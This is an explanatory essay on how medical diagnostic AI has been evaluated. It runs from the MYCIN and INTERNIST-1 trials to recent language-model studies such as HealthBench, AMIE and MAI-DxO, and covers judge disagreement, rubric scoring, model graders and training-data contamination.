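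A prescriber can also avoid missing an organism by giving every patient several drugs. The county hospital's doctors missed nothing, but they gave two or three drugs to eight of the ten patients, and six of those eight needed only one drug or none. Extra drugs increase the risk of side effects and of a further infection with something the drugs do not kill. The lowest-rated faculty member also missed nothing, while the highest-rated one missed the tuberculosis. The same people ranked differently on agreement with specialists than on success against the actual organism, which is a good reason to report both.

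### Whether MYCIN beat the specialists

Yu and colleagues wrote that the judges rated MYCIN higher than any of the nine human prescribers. It led the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80, so one judge changing his mind about two of MYCIN's prescriptions would have erased the lead. When the team instead counted the cases in which most judges approved the treatment, MYCIN tied with the treatment the patients had actually received, at seven out of ten.

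The study used an F test to check whether the differences between the ten prescribers could be due to chance. The test compares the variation between prescribers' average scores with the variation between judges scoring the same prescriber. If all ten were equally good, the ratio should be about 1. It was 3.29, and chance would produce a ratio that large less than one time in a hundred. The ten were therefore not all equally good. The F test does not identify which of them differed, but the student's score of 24 was far below most of the others.

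The test used 80 scores, each the number of one prescriber's ten treatments that one judge accepted. The published ratio of 3.29 implies that the judges' scores for the same prescriber had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 1.7 out of 10. The team compared individual prescribers using Tukey's test, which allows for the large number of possible pairs. With that spread, two prescribers had to be about 22 ratings apart, out of 80, before the test would treat the difference as real. Only the student was that far behind anyone. MYCIN finished only 18 ratings ahead of the lowest-rated faculty member, so the trial does not show that it was better than any of the specialists.

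This calculation accounts for differences between judges but not for the choice of the ten patients, and the prescribers might have ranked differently on another ten. Yu and colleagues called the small number of cases the trial's main limitation. Adding more would have been hard, because each judge already had to study ten complex cases and rate 100 prescriptions.

The choice of patients also limits the result. In six of the ten, the laboratory had seen no organism in the stained spinal fluid, so the prescribers had to rely on the clinical picture. Yu and colleagues expected that the judges would have agreed more on routine cases, and they feared that consecutive admissions would have been too similar to test either the program or the doctors. That is a fair reason to choose hard and varied cases, but with such cases neither MYCIN's 65% nor the faculty's 55.5% can be read as a success rate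 for the patients a hospital would normally see. The 1976 trial, which took patients as they came, was better in this respect. Yu and colleagues added that several hundred other cases had confirmed MYCIN's competence in meningitis, but gave no scores for them.

### How often the judges agreed

In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reexamined the 800 ratings to see how far the judges could be trusted. His analysis appears in *The Problem of Evaluation*.

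He began with the 37 ratings, 4.6% of the total, in which judges had contradicted themselves. In 15, a judge had rejected a prescription identical to his own, and in the other 22, a judge had rated identical treatments for the same patient differently. The most likely cause was that the form showed doses as well as drugs. The team had told the judges to rate only the choice of drugs, since a separate question covered doses, but some apparently let a dose they disliked affect their rating.

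Disagreement between judges was a much bigger problem. Letsinger called a prescription undecided if three, four or five of the eight judges accepted it, meaning there was no two-thirds majority either way. Of the 100 prescriptions, 53 were undecided. The judges were published authorities on meningitis and had identical information, but on average two of them gave the same verdict on a prescription 59.1% of the time. This was only slightly more often than chance, since 428 of the 800 ratings (53.5%) were acceptances, and two people who accepted that share at random would agree about 50% of the time.

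Letsinger looked for a pattern that would explain the disagreement and let him correct for it. The disagreement was spread fairly evenly across patients and prescribers, so he couldn't remove it by setting aside one or two confusing patients or one eccentric prescriber. Adjusting the scores of more lenient judges wouldn't have helped either, because pairs of judges who accepted similar shares of the prescriptions agreed with each other no more than other pairs did. He also found no clear division into rival schools of thought. Three of the judges agreed with one another more than average, and so did two others, but another judge agreed more than average with all five.

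So much disagreement pulls everyone's score towards the middle. If judges agreed no more often than they disagreed, every prescriber would get about 40 acceptable ratings out of 80, however good or bad they were. Seven of the ten prescribers in this trial scored between 44 and 52. The ratings could distinguish a student from most of the specialists, but could hardly have distinguished an excellent specialist from an adequate one. Yu and colleagues concluded that MYCIN compared favourably with Stanford's specialists, and the scores support this, but a program somewhat worse than the specialists could easily have scored about the same.

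### What a score of 75% was worth

MYCIN's 65% rating on meningitis was lower than the 75% that had disappointed the team, but it was a much better result because the same judges approved only 55.5% of the faculty specialists' prescriptions. Judges could evidently reject a prescription that was not a mistake, because they would have added a second drug where another expert would not. The 90% target was based on the assumption that experts agree far more than they do.

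The team added that 75% was better than Stanford's faculty could generally achieve under the same criteria. That stretches the evidence a little, because the 75% came from trials on patients with blood infections, with different panels of judges who knew they were rating a program. Those judges didn't rate any doctor's prescriptions alongside MYCIN's, so nobody knows what a specialist would have scored. The meningitis trial makes 75% look respectable, but the only fair comparison is between MYCIN's 65% and the other scores in the same table. *The Problem of Evaluation* also gives the faculty's best ratings as 70 to 80%, but no faculty member scored above 62.5% in the published table.

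How well MYCIN did also depends on which experts it is compared with. Letsinger scored the judges on the same scale as the prescribers. The ten prescribers had produced only about four different treatments per patient, so a judge's own choice usually matched one that the other seven judges had already rated. This let him score 71 of the judges' 80 choices. The judges averaged 69.9%, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN, the highest-scoring prescriber in the published table.

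This comparison probably makes the judges look better than they were. No prescriber had made the nine choices that could not be scored, and colleagues might well have rejected some of them. The judges were also supposed to write down their own treatment before turning the page to the ten prescriptions, but nothing stopped them from looking first, and the list could have reminded them of a drug or diagnosis they had overlooked. The Stanford faculty had written their prescriptions without seeing anyone else's.

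## Language-model answers graded by doctors, rubrics and other models

MYCIN's last trial needed 800 ratings from eight specialists to assess one program on ten patients. Few testers can match that effort for LLMs, because developers release new models every few months and a single answer can run to several paragraphs. Some researchers still ask doctors to judge every answer blind. Others give the judges a rubric, a list of points that earn or lose an answer marks. OpenAI has a language model apply the rubric.

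### Second opinions on emergency patients

Brodeur and colleagues ran the modern experiment most like the MYCIN trial at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They tested whether o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, could give good second opinions on real emergency patients. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an early version of their paper, describes the method in detail.

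The researchers chose 80 patients at random from those who came to the emergency room during a two-week period and were then admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. For each patient, they copied the medical record as it stood at three points. At triage, the record held little more than a nurse's note, the main complaint, the vital signs and a presumptive diagnosis. The emergency doctor then added an examination, laboratory results and scan reports, and the admitting team later added its own notes. At each point, o1, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o and two specialists in internal medicine read the same text and wrote a differential diagnosis. The researchers kept the first five diagnoses on each list.

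Two other internists judged the lists. They had read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. They gave a list 0 if nothing on it came close to that diagnosis and 5 if the list contained it exactly. A score of 4 or 5 counted as correct. The published results cover 76 patients:

| Point in care | o1 correct | Doctor 1 correct | Doctor 2 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
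| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

In the early version, which had 79 patients and slightly lower percentages for everyone, Brodeur and colleagues claimed superhuman performance in every experiment. They dropped the word "superhuman" from the version published in *Science* and added that o1 did not always clearly improve on earlier models.

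They stressed that o1's lead was widest at triage, when the least information was available. That is true for doctor 1, but the lead over doctor 2 was slightly wider after the emergency doctor's assessment. The lead narrowed more clearly at admission, when o1 was only two patients ahead of doctor 1 and the differences were no longer statistically significant. This may be partly because the record by then included the admitting team's own assessment and plan, so a reader could find the team's diagnosis there without working it out.

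The experiment compared o1 with only two doctors, so it cannot show how o1 would do against doctors in general. After the emergency doctor's assessment, o1 was right about eight more patients than doctor 1, but doctor 1 was right about seven more than doctor 2. Both doctors were internists, not emergency physicians, who do this work every day, and neither could see or examine the patients. The hospital had admitted everyone in the sample, so the results don't measure how well o1 recognizes patients who can safely go home. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out, in the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions, that nobody had analysed which patients o1 got wrong, such as whether they were mostly elderly or did not speak English.

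*Performance evaluation of large language models* (2026), a study at a hospital in Zhejiang, China, compared five models with 15 junior emergency doctors on 154 real cases. It used more patients and doctors than the Boston study. DeepSeek-V3 got the main diagnosis right in 90.0% of cases and GPT-4o in 86.0%, compared with 77.5% for the doctors. This supports the Boston result, although junior doctors are easier to beat than specialists.

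### Hiding which answers came from a machine

Lists of diagnoses are harder to disguise than MYCIN's prescriptions were, because a doctor might write "PE" where an LLM writes "pulmonary embolism". Brodeur and colleagues therefore had one program extract the diagnoses from each answer and a language model spell out the abbreviations. An emergency physician compared 100 of the rewritten lists with the originals and found one whose meaning had changed, because the software had turned it into a list of follow-up tests.

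Brodeur and colleagues then checked whether the disguise had worked, which Yu and colleagues did not report doing for MYCIN. Brodeur's team concluded that it had, because both judges usually answered "can't tell" when asked who had written a list. But one judge guessed the source of 16.4% of the lists and was right for 15.2% of all lists, so more than nine in ten of that judge's guesses were correct. The other guessed for 5.6% and was right for 3.1%, little better than chance. The first judge could apparently recognize the source of about one list in seven, so a bias for or against machines could have affected those scores.

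The judges also co-wrote the paper and had set the final diagnoses, whereas MYCIN's judges were outsiders. Blinding protects against bias from a judge who wants the model to do well, but only on lists whose source the judge can't identify.

The two judges gave the same score to 496 of 911 lists, or 54%. Pairs of MYCIN's judges agreed 59% of the time, but that was only slightly better than chance. Kappa, a statistic that allows for chance agreement, is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.51 in the Boston experiment and works out at about 0.18 from the MYCIN figures. The Boston judges had an easier job, because they were comparing each list with a diagnosis they had already settled, while MYCIN's judges had to decide whether they approved of a treatment.

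### Rubrics and long answers

Decisions about what to do next rarely have a single right answer. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview on such decisions using five vignettes and their rubrics from an earlier trial of GPT-4. Each vignette came with questions about the patient's care, and two doctors marked the model's answers against the rubric.

o1-preview's median score was 89%. In the earlier trial, GPT-4 alone had scored 42%, doctors who could use GPT-4 had scored 41%, and doctors with only conventional resources, such as internet searches, had scored 34%. There were 46 doctors in each group.

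The blogger allenlimd objected in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that this rubric rewards long lists. The objection also appeared as an online letter at *Science*. One question, about a patient who is losing weight without trying, offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary or wrong tests. A scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, as does asking whether the patient can afford enough food.

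Suppose a doctor names the six tests she would order first, and all six are on the list of 19. She scores 32%, though she may well have thought of some of the missing items and seen no need to write them down. A model that names 40 tests, including 17 on the list, scores 89%, even if the other 23 would waste money or harm the patient.

Not every question works this way. As allenlimd acknowledged, one on antibiotics gives no points for clinically wrong choices. Length also can't easily explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 can produce long lists too but scored only 42% on the same rubric. In the emergency experiment, where nobody could gain by listing more than five diagnoses, o1 still did better than both doctors.

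Evidence from other hospitals is mixed. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026) compared models with doctors at writing ward-round records for poisoned patients. DeepSeek earned almost full marks for listing the diseases to consider, but the doctors did better at stating the current diagnosis. GPT-5.1 tended to list the right diagnosis without putting it first. In the Zhejiang study, however, the models beat the junior doctors on both the main diagnosis and the completeness of their lists.

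Another of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments shows how much depends on what a rubric measures. They scored o1-preview on 20 teaching cases, each in four stages, using a 10-point scale for how well a doctor documents clinical reasoning. The model earned full marks on 78 of 80 answers, and senior doctors on 28 of 80. On the same cases, they also counted how many of the diagnoses too dangerous to miss each model or doctor listed at triage. On this count, o1-preview did not do significantly better than the senior doctors, the residents or GPT-4.

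The management experiment has another weakness that the MYCIN trial avoided. The doctors who graded o1-preview's management answers did not grade the human answers, which other graders had already scored for the earlier trial. If the new graders were more lenient, that would explain some of the 55-point gap between o1-preview and the unaided doctors. The two new graders agreed well with each other (kappa 0.71), but both could still have been more lenient than the previous ones.

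### HealthBench and its model grader

OpenAI released HealthBench, a much larger rubric test, in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The test contains 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and a patient or clinician. OpenAI generated some of them artificially and got others from people trying to make models fail. The physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, for a total of 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation.

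HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes how HealthBench scores replies. The model under test reads a conversation and replies to the last message. GPT-4.1, the grader, then checks the reply against each criterion in turn. TechRound explained that a criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful. The reply's score is its total divided by the highest total possible.

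In an invented example, a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a fever of 38.5°C and asks which medicine to give. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the parent to get medical care urgently, 5 for asking whether the baby is feeding, and 5 for plain language. It deducts 6 for recommending ibuprofen, which is unsuitable at that age. A reply that urges immediate care in plain language, but recommends ibuprofen and doesn't ask about feeding, gets 10 + 5 − 6 = 9 points out of 20, or 0.45.

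OpenAI tested its grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing its judgments with those of doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. The grader could still often be wrong, because doctors may not agree with one another very often. It could also have a consistent bias, because a grader that scored answers in its own style slightly too high could still agree with doctors most of the time.

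That possibility matters here because GPT-4.1 graded its own answers. Its answers and o3's both scored higher than answers physicians had written.

### Newer versions and current scores

In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help with consultations, documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported that about a third of the benchmark's examples came from doctors deliberately looking for models' weaknesses. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for health professionals.

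Scores have since risen further. The 2026 figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and those for o1 and o3 come from earlier results that OpenAI published. None of the figures is adjusted for length.

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | not given |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 33.8 | 57.2 |
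| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 31.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 34.2 | 68.2 |

On the original HealthBench, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly lower than o3, a much older model. OpenAI thinks HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, the point at which flaws and disagreements in the scoring hide any further improvement. It now recommends HealthBench Professional for comparing the best models, partly because gains on it have better predicted gains on the company's other private tests.

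Disagreement among doctors may help explain the ceiling. GPT-6 Astra scores 95.4 before any adjustment on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated, and 56.9 on the full test. If some of the other criteria reflect one doctor's preference, a model could lose points for an answer that another doctor would have approved, as MYCIN did when it prescribed penicillin alone. The gap may also exist because the consensus criteria are easier to meet.

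OpenAI has also accepted that long answers have an unfair advantage on these tests, and it now adjusts scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, longer ones lose points and shorter ones gain them. On HealthBench Professional, the penalty is 1.47 points for every extra 500 characters. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.5 wrote longer answers and lost 5.4 points.

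The adjustment discourages padding, but it penalizes a paragraph recommending unnecessary tests as much as one explaining when to call an ambulance. A rubric could instead deduct points for each unnecessary test, but someone would have to decide in advance which tests are unnecessary for each patient.

### What happens when a specialist no longer reads the answer

The modern tests have gained cases at the expense of judges:

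| Test | Cases | Who graded each answer | Human comparators |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN meningitis trial, 1979 | 10 | 8 outside specialists | 8 people at Stanford, plus the treatment actually given |
| Emergency patients, 2026 | 76, each at 3 points | 2 doctors | 2 internists |
| Management vignettes, 2026 | 5 | 2 doctors with a rubric | 92 doctors from an earlier trial |
| HealthBench, 2025 | 5,000 | GPT-4.1 with a rubric | Answers written by physicians |

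A specialist can reject a whole plan because of one fault. A paediatrician might well have called the invented reply about the baby's fever unacceptable, yet it scored 0.45, the same score that a harmless but incomplete reply could get. A specialist can also recognize good ideas and dangerous suggestions that the rubric's writers did not anticipate, while a model grader that follows the rubric faithfully will miss them.

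Marking each answer as a whole recovers some of what an additive rubric loses. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, does this in its MLCR-AA benchmark, where an answer counts only if it is complete and contradicts nothing in the record. The company also reports completeness and accuracy separately, whereas an additive rubric would combine the two kinds of failure in one number. The best accuracy score was 98.9% and the best completeness score was 64.8%, so even the best models left things out far more often than they contradicted the record.

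Model graders allow testing on a scale that doctors could not manage. A developer can test every new model on all 5,000 HealthBench conversations, with tens of thousands of separate judgements each time. Chance affects the average much less with that many conversations than it did with MYCIN's ten patients, and testers can look separately at different languages or kinds of question. Doctors can also read a written rubric and point to any criterion they disagree with, much as they could dispute a single number in INTERNIST-1's disease profiles.

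But more conversations do not correct a bias that all the rubrics share. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries whose feedback both shapes ChatGPT's responses and becomes criteria for testing it. A model developed with their advice may have learned their preferences, including ones that other doctors do not share. MYCIN's first trial had a similar problem because all its judges were from Stanford.

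OpenAI still uses human judges for some comparisons. For the same 2026 announcement, physicians wrote answers to typical health questions, and a separate panel of physicians compared them with the models' answers. Across 3,500 reviewed answers, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and older models, and found that it less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed. Using a physician panel is closer to the MYCIN design than using a model grader, and makes it less likely that bias in GPT-4.1's grading alone explains the models' lead over doctors. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether the panel knew which answers came from a doctor.

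### Scoring against the experts' own disagreement

In the 1970s, Cohen asked whether experts approve of a program's choices as often as they approve of one another's. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) proposed turning a similar comparison into a score by dividing a model's agreement with a group of experts by the experts' agreement among themselves. A score above 1 means the model agrees with the experts more than they agree with each other.

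They had seven resident physicians read 360 conversations between a doctor and a patient and give three possible diagnoses for each. The models did the same. For the measure they call relative recall, two lists agree on a case if they have at least one diagnosis in common. For relative precision, what matters is how many of the nine possible pairs of diagnoses match. Both measures then use the same formula:

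> Score = [(1 − H) × highest model–expert agreement + H × average model–expert agreement] ÷ [(1 − H) × lowest expert–expert agreement + H × average expert–expert agreement]

H is a "hardness" setting between 0 and 1. At 1, the formula compares the two averages. At 0, it compares the model's agreement with its closest expert to the agreement between the two experts who differ most.

The choice of H can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model agrees with the experts on 60% of cases on average, and on 70% with the closest expert. The experts agree with each other on 65% of cases on average, but the most divided pair agrees on only 45%. The model fails with H at 1, where it scores 60 ÷ 65 = 0.92, but passes with H at 0, where it scores 70 ÷ 45 = 1.56. When H is near 0, a single careless expert can make the test easier for every model.

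The stricter version can also be applied to MYCIN. The meningitis judges accepted 65% of its prescriptions, and in Letsinger's analysis the judges' own choices averaged 69.9% approval. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.93, so MYCIN came close to the level of agreement among the judges but did not reach it. The Stanford faculty's 55.5% gives 0.79. These ratios use approval of treatments instead of matching diagnoses, and the comparison probably favors the judges, but they are easier to interpret than the 65% alone.

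Kopanichuk and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 did best, though not meaningfully better than GPT-4o or the Russian model GigaChat-Max. The best models agreed with the residents at least as well as the residents agreed with one another. Llama-405B, an open model from Meta, had a relative recall below 1 even with H at 0.

Software classified pairs of diagnoses as the same or different, using several language models' answers among other evidence. It was right on 98% of test pairs, largely because most pairs plainly did not match. About one in ten of the matches it reported was wrong, and it missed about one in ten real matches. In one published example, it matched pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the reproductive organs, with interstitial cystitis, a chronic bladder condition.

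Dividing by the experts' agreement also cannot reveal a mistake that all the experts make, and a model that makes the same mistake scores higher for it. Kopanichuk and colleagues could have checked for this, because in half of the conversations two experts acted out a consultation, and the one playing the patient knew which disease the patient was supposed to have. Scoring the models and the residents against those diseases would have shown whether the models that agreed most with the residents were also right most often.

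## Tests on published hospital cases

Testers who use published case conferences avoid much of the argument over which answer is correct, but they must still decide how to score a system's answers. For example, a system that ranks the correct disease third passes under some scoring rules and fails under others.

### The INTERNIST-1 trial

In their 1982 trial of INTERNIST-1, Miller and colleagues used case conferences from 1969, none of which the program had been given before. They entered only the findings that each conference's expert discussant had known before the pathologist reported.

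Many of the patients had several diseases, so the 19 cases included 43 major diagnoses, meaning diseases central to the patient's problem. Each was scored separately. A diagnosis counted as correct if the pathologists confirmed it or if everyone agreed that the patient had the syndrome. INTERNIST-1 could earn credit for a firm diagnosis, where it gave one disease as its conclusion, or for a tentative one, where it reached no conclusion but ranked the correct disease first. Miller and colleagues applied the same rules to the discussants and to the clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital, where the patients had been treated.

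| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, firm | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| All correct (of 43) | 25 (58%) | 28 (65%) | 35 (81%) |
| Wrong, firm | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong, tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| All wrong | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found three fewer diseases than the hospital's clinicians, but with only 19 patients that difference means little. If only firm answers count, the scores drop to 40%, 53% and 67%, and the program found six fewer than the clinicians. A correct disease ranked second received no credit, and the disease ranked above it counted as a wrong diagnosis. Miller and colleagues did not report how many of the program's 18 misses appeared lower on its lists, so nobody can calculate its score under a more lenient rule.

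The discussants found the most diseases, but they also committed to the most wrong diagnoses. Of the diagnoses INTERNIST-1 put forward, 69% were correct, compared with 68% for the clinicians and 73% for the discussants. A count of correct answers alone would not show that the discussants found more diseases than the program mainly because they named more, 48 to its 36.

INTERNIST-1 and the doctors often had trouble with the same patients. In four of the five situations where the program made a firm wrong diagnosis, the discussants were wrong too. But it also made a correct diagnosis in seven situations where the clinicians or the discussant had failed to.

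### The 23 cases left out

Miller and colleagues looked through the first 42 cases of 1969 and rejected 23 because the knowledge base lacked at least one of their major diagnoses. They argued that these cases would not be a fair test, and said the missing diseases were no rarer or more complex than those in the cases they kept.

Testing the program only on diseases it covered was a reasonable way to find out how well it reasoned about them, but a poor guide to how it would do in a hospital, where nobody knows in advance which patients have a covered disease. INTERNIST-1 covered an estimated 70 to 75% of all diagnoses. If it found 58% of those and none of the rest, it would find 41 to 44% overall. The clinicians had no such limit, so their lead would grow from 7 percentage points to more than 20. Even the 41 to 44% figure may be too high, because the program might attribute the findings of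 a disease it didn't cover to something else.

Project members also read the final diagnoses before anyone translated the cases into the program's vocabulary, so the diagnoses could have influenced which findings they entered.

Testers cannot look up which diseases an LLM covers and drop the other cases, so its scores reflect the gaps in its knowledge. In this respect, they are more realistic than INTERNIST-1's 58%.

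### First on the list or anywhere on it

Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview 143 case conferences published between 2021 and September 2024. The model ranked the correct disease first in 52% of cases and included it somewhere in its list of diagnoses in 78.3%. When they also counted diagnoses that were very close or might have helped, the second figure rose to 97.9%.

In one of their examples, the patient had an infection with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals or fish. o1-preview ranked anthrax of the skin as the most likely diagnosis, tularaemia second and the *Erysipelothrix* infection third. Brodeur and colleagues gave the list full marks, but under the 1982 rules it would have counted as both a missed diagnosis and a wrong one.

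The closest equivalent to INTERNIST-1's 58% is therefore o1-preview's 52%, although o1-preview's test was harder because it wasn't limited to diseases the model covered. The more generous scoring rule is better suited to a doctor who wants a list of diagnoses to consider than to one who will act on the first suggestion.

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, reported both kinds of score for AMIE, Google's medical system, on 302 case conferences from 2013 to 2023. This version of AMIE used PaLM 2, an older Google model. Twenty specialists in internal medicine worked on the same cases, first unaided and then with internet search and other references, either with or without AMIE. Other specialists scored the lists of possible diagnoses without knowing where each list came from.

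| | Correct disease first | Correct disease in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |
| Doctors, unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |

AMIE included the correct disease in its top ten almost 15 points more often than doctors who could search, but ranked it first only 5 points more often. Doctors with AMIE ranked the correct disease first barely more often than doctors with search did. Most of the benefit was in getting the disease onto the list.

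AMIE always gave ten diagnoses, while unaided doctors gave a median of six. McDuff and colleagues cut each of AMIE's lists to the length of the doctor's and found almost no change in its score, so longer lists do not explain its lead. The specialists also rated how appropriate each list was, and AMIE's lists scored higher than the doctors'. These ratings gave some protection against rewarding a system for guessing widely, though the study did not count wrong diagnoses.

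### Charging for each test

A model can also raise its chance of including the right test by suggesting many. Brodeur and colleagues had two doctors score o1-preview's testing plans for 136 case conferences. The doctors judged 87.5% of the plans correct, but some were very long. One patient's doctors had started by measuring her blood ammonia, which was high. The model's plan for her had 20 steps and did not include that test.

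Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 case conferences into exercises that began with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or model could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single diagnosis. Each round of questions counted as a $300 visit, and each test cost what a large American health system charged for it.

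Nori and colleagues gave the whole case file to a language model, called the gatekeeper, which answered the questions and supplied the test results. At first it replied "not available" when the published case did not include a test, but this hinted that the doctor was on the wrong track. They therefore had it invent results consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians checked 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and agreed that none had given away the diagnosis.

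Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one looks for cheaper alternatives, and one checks the panel's work. The table gives its results with OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model.

| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
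| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

One patient had drunk hand sanitizer while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. Used on its own, o3 focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. A question from MAI-DxO about swallowing hand sanitizer, followed by a confirming blood test, led to the right diagnosis for $795. An accuracy score would show which diagnosis was right, but not that o3 had ordered an unnecessary scan.

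The doctors' score warrants more caution. They could not consult language models or other online sources, including search engines, which could have led them to the published answers. Seventeen of the 21 worked in primary care, where a doctor would refer many of these patients to a specialist. The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the models' figures cover all 304. The models did better on those 56 than on the full set, so this difference does not explain their lead.

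### Which doctors the machine has to beat

The scores from these studies cannot be ranked together. INTERNIST-1's 58% is a share of diagnoses, with several per patient, while AMIE's 59.1% is a share of patients. MAI-DxO had to commit to one disease, but it could ask for more information first, and its answer counted as correct if a model grader gave it at least 4 out of 5. The cases also come from different years.

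Comparing models on the same cases is safer. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview on a set of cases that included 70 from an earlier study of GPT-4. o1-preview listed the exact disease or one very close to it in 88.6% of those 70 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 72.9%. o1-preview did better on 17 cases, GPT-4 did better on 5, and they tied on the rest.

The human opponents have also changed. In 1982, INTERNIST-1 competed against the hospital's own clinicians and an expert whom the conference's organizers had asked to discuss the case. The experts found 81% of the diseases. The doctors in Microsoft's study scored 19.9%, and the unaided doctors in the AMIE study put the right disease first 15.9% of the time. Different scoring and different cases account for some of that gap, but generalists without references are also much easier to beat than experts. Beating them is still useful evidence because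 most patients see a generalist first, though it does not show that a model is better than the specialist the generalist would refer them to.

*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) compares case discussions written by an AI system, Dr. CaBot, with those of the original discussants. Dr. CaBot uses an OpenAI model that searches medical abstracts and reads two similar past cases before writing a full discussion of the new one. Five internists compared its discussions with the published ones for 31 cases, without knowing which was which. They also rated both discussions for 22 of these cases and preferred CaBot's on all four measures, including the quality of the differential diagnosis and of the citations.

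The blinded internists correctly identified whether a discussion came from CaBot or the human in only 16 of 62 attempts, when guessing would have got about 31 right. A score so far below half suggests that they often saw a difference but took the machine for the human, although Buckley and colleagues concluded that physicians could not tell the two apart. The internists may therefore have preferred CaBot partly for its style. They also rated the quality of the discussion, not how often each side reached the pathologist's diagnosis.

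### Whether the model had seen the answers

Miller and colleagues' test could still have been contaminated even though they picked an unused year, because Myers or another clinician who helped write the disease profiles might have read the 1969 conferences when they came out. An LLM's training text may include both the conferences and later articles that discuss them.

Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by splitting their cases at October 2023, when o1-preview's main training text ends. The model listed the correct disease in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones (p = 0.59). If the model were equally good on both groups, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 59% of the time.

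That is weak evidence that memory played no part. The percentages correspond to 87 of 109 earlier cases and 25 of 34 later ones. With so few later cases, the margin of error on the 6-point gap is about 17 points either way, so the result could reflect either no advantage from memory or an advantage of 20 points.

More cases would narrow that margin but would not fix the other problems. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) made a similar before-and-after comparison on a different task and did not conclude that its test was free of contamination. The earlier and later groups may differ in difficulty. If the later cases are easier, a model could score the same on both groups even though memory helped it with the earlier one. A developer's stated cutoff also doesn't show which documents were in the training text.

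A publication date also doesn't show when a text first became public. For a test of skin diagnosis, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) started with 1,372 case reports catalogued under 2025 or later. For 96 of them (7%), the report or an early version had been public before 1 January 2025.

Testers can also check whether a model has memorized a case by asking it to recite the text. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models the title and first sentence of a published case report and asked for the second sentence word for word. The results suggested that the models were unlikely to have memorized the reports. *EarlyDx* (2026) used a similar test on radiology reports from a widely used hospital database. It compared each model's continuation with the real one and, as a control,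 with a randomly chosen report, because radiologists use so many stock phrases that some overlap is inevitable. But a model that fails to recite a report may still have learned from it. To diagnose a case from a case conference, it would only need to remember that a particular odd combination of symptoms went with a particular rare disease.

A developer can check for memorized cases better than an outsider can, because it can search its model's training text. McDuff and colleagues, who all worked for Google, separately scored the 56 cases they classed as having no overlap with that text. On these, AMIE ranked the correct disease first more often than on the full set (35.4% against 29.2%) but had it in the top ten slightly less often (55.4% against 59.1%). Memorization should raise both scores on the cases with overlap, so this mixed result is fairly reassuring, though 56 cases is again a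 small number.

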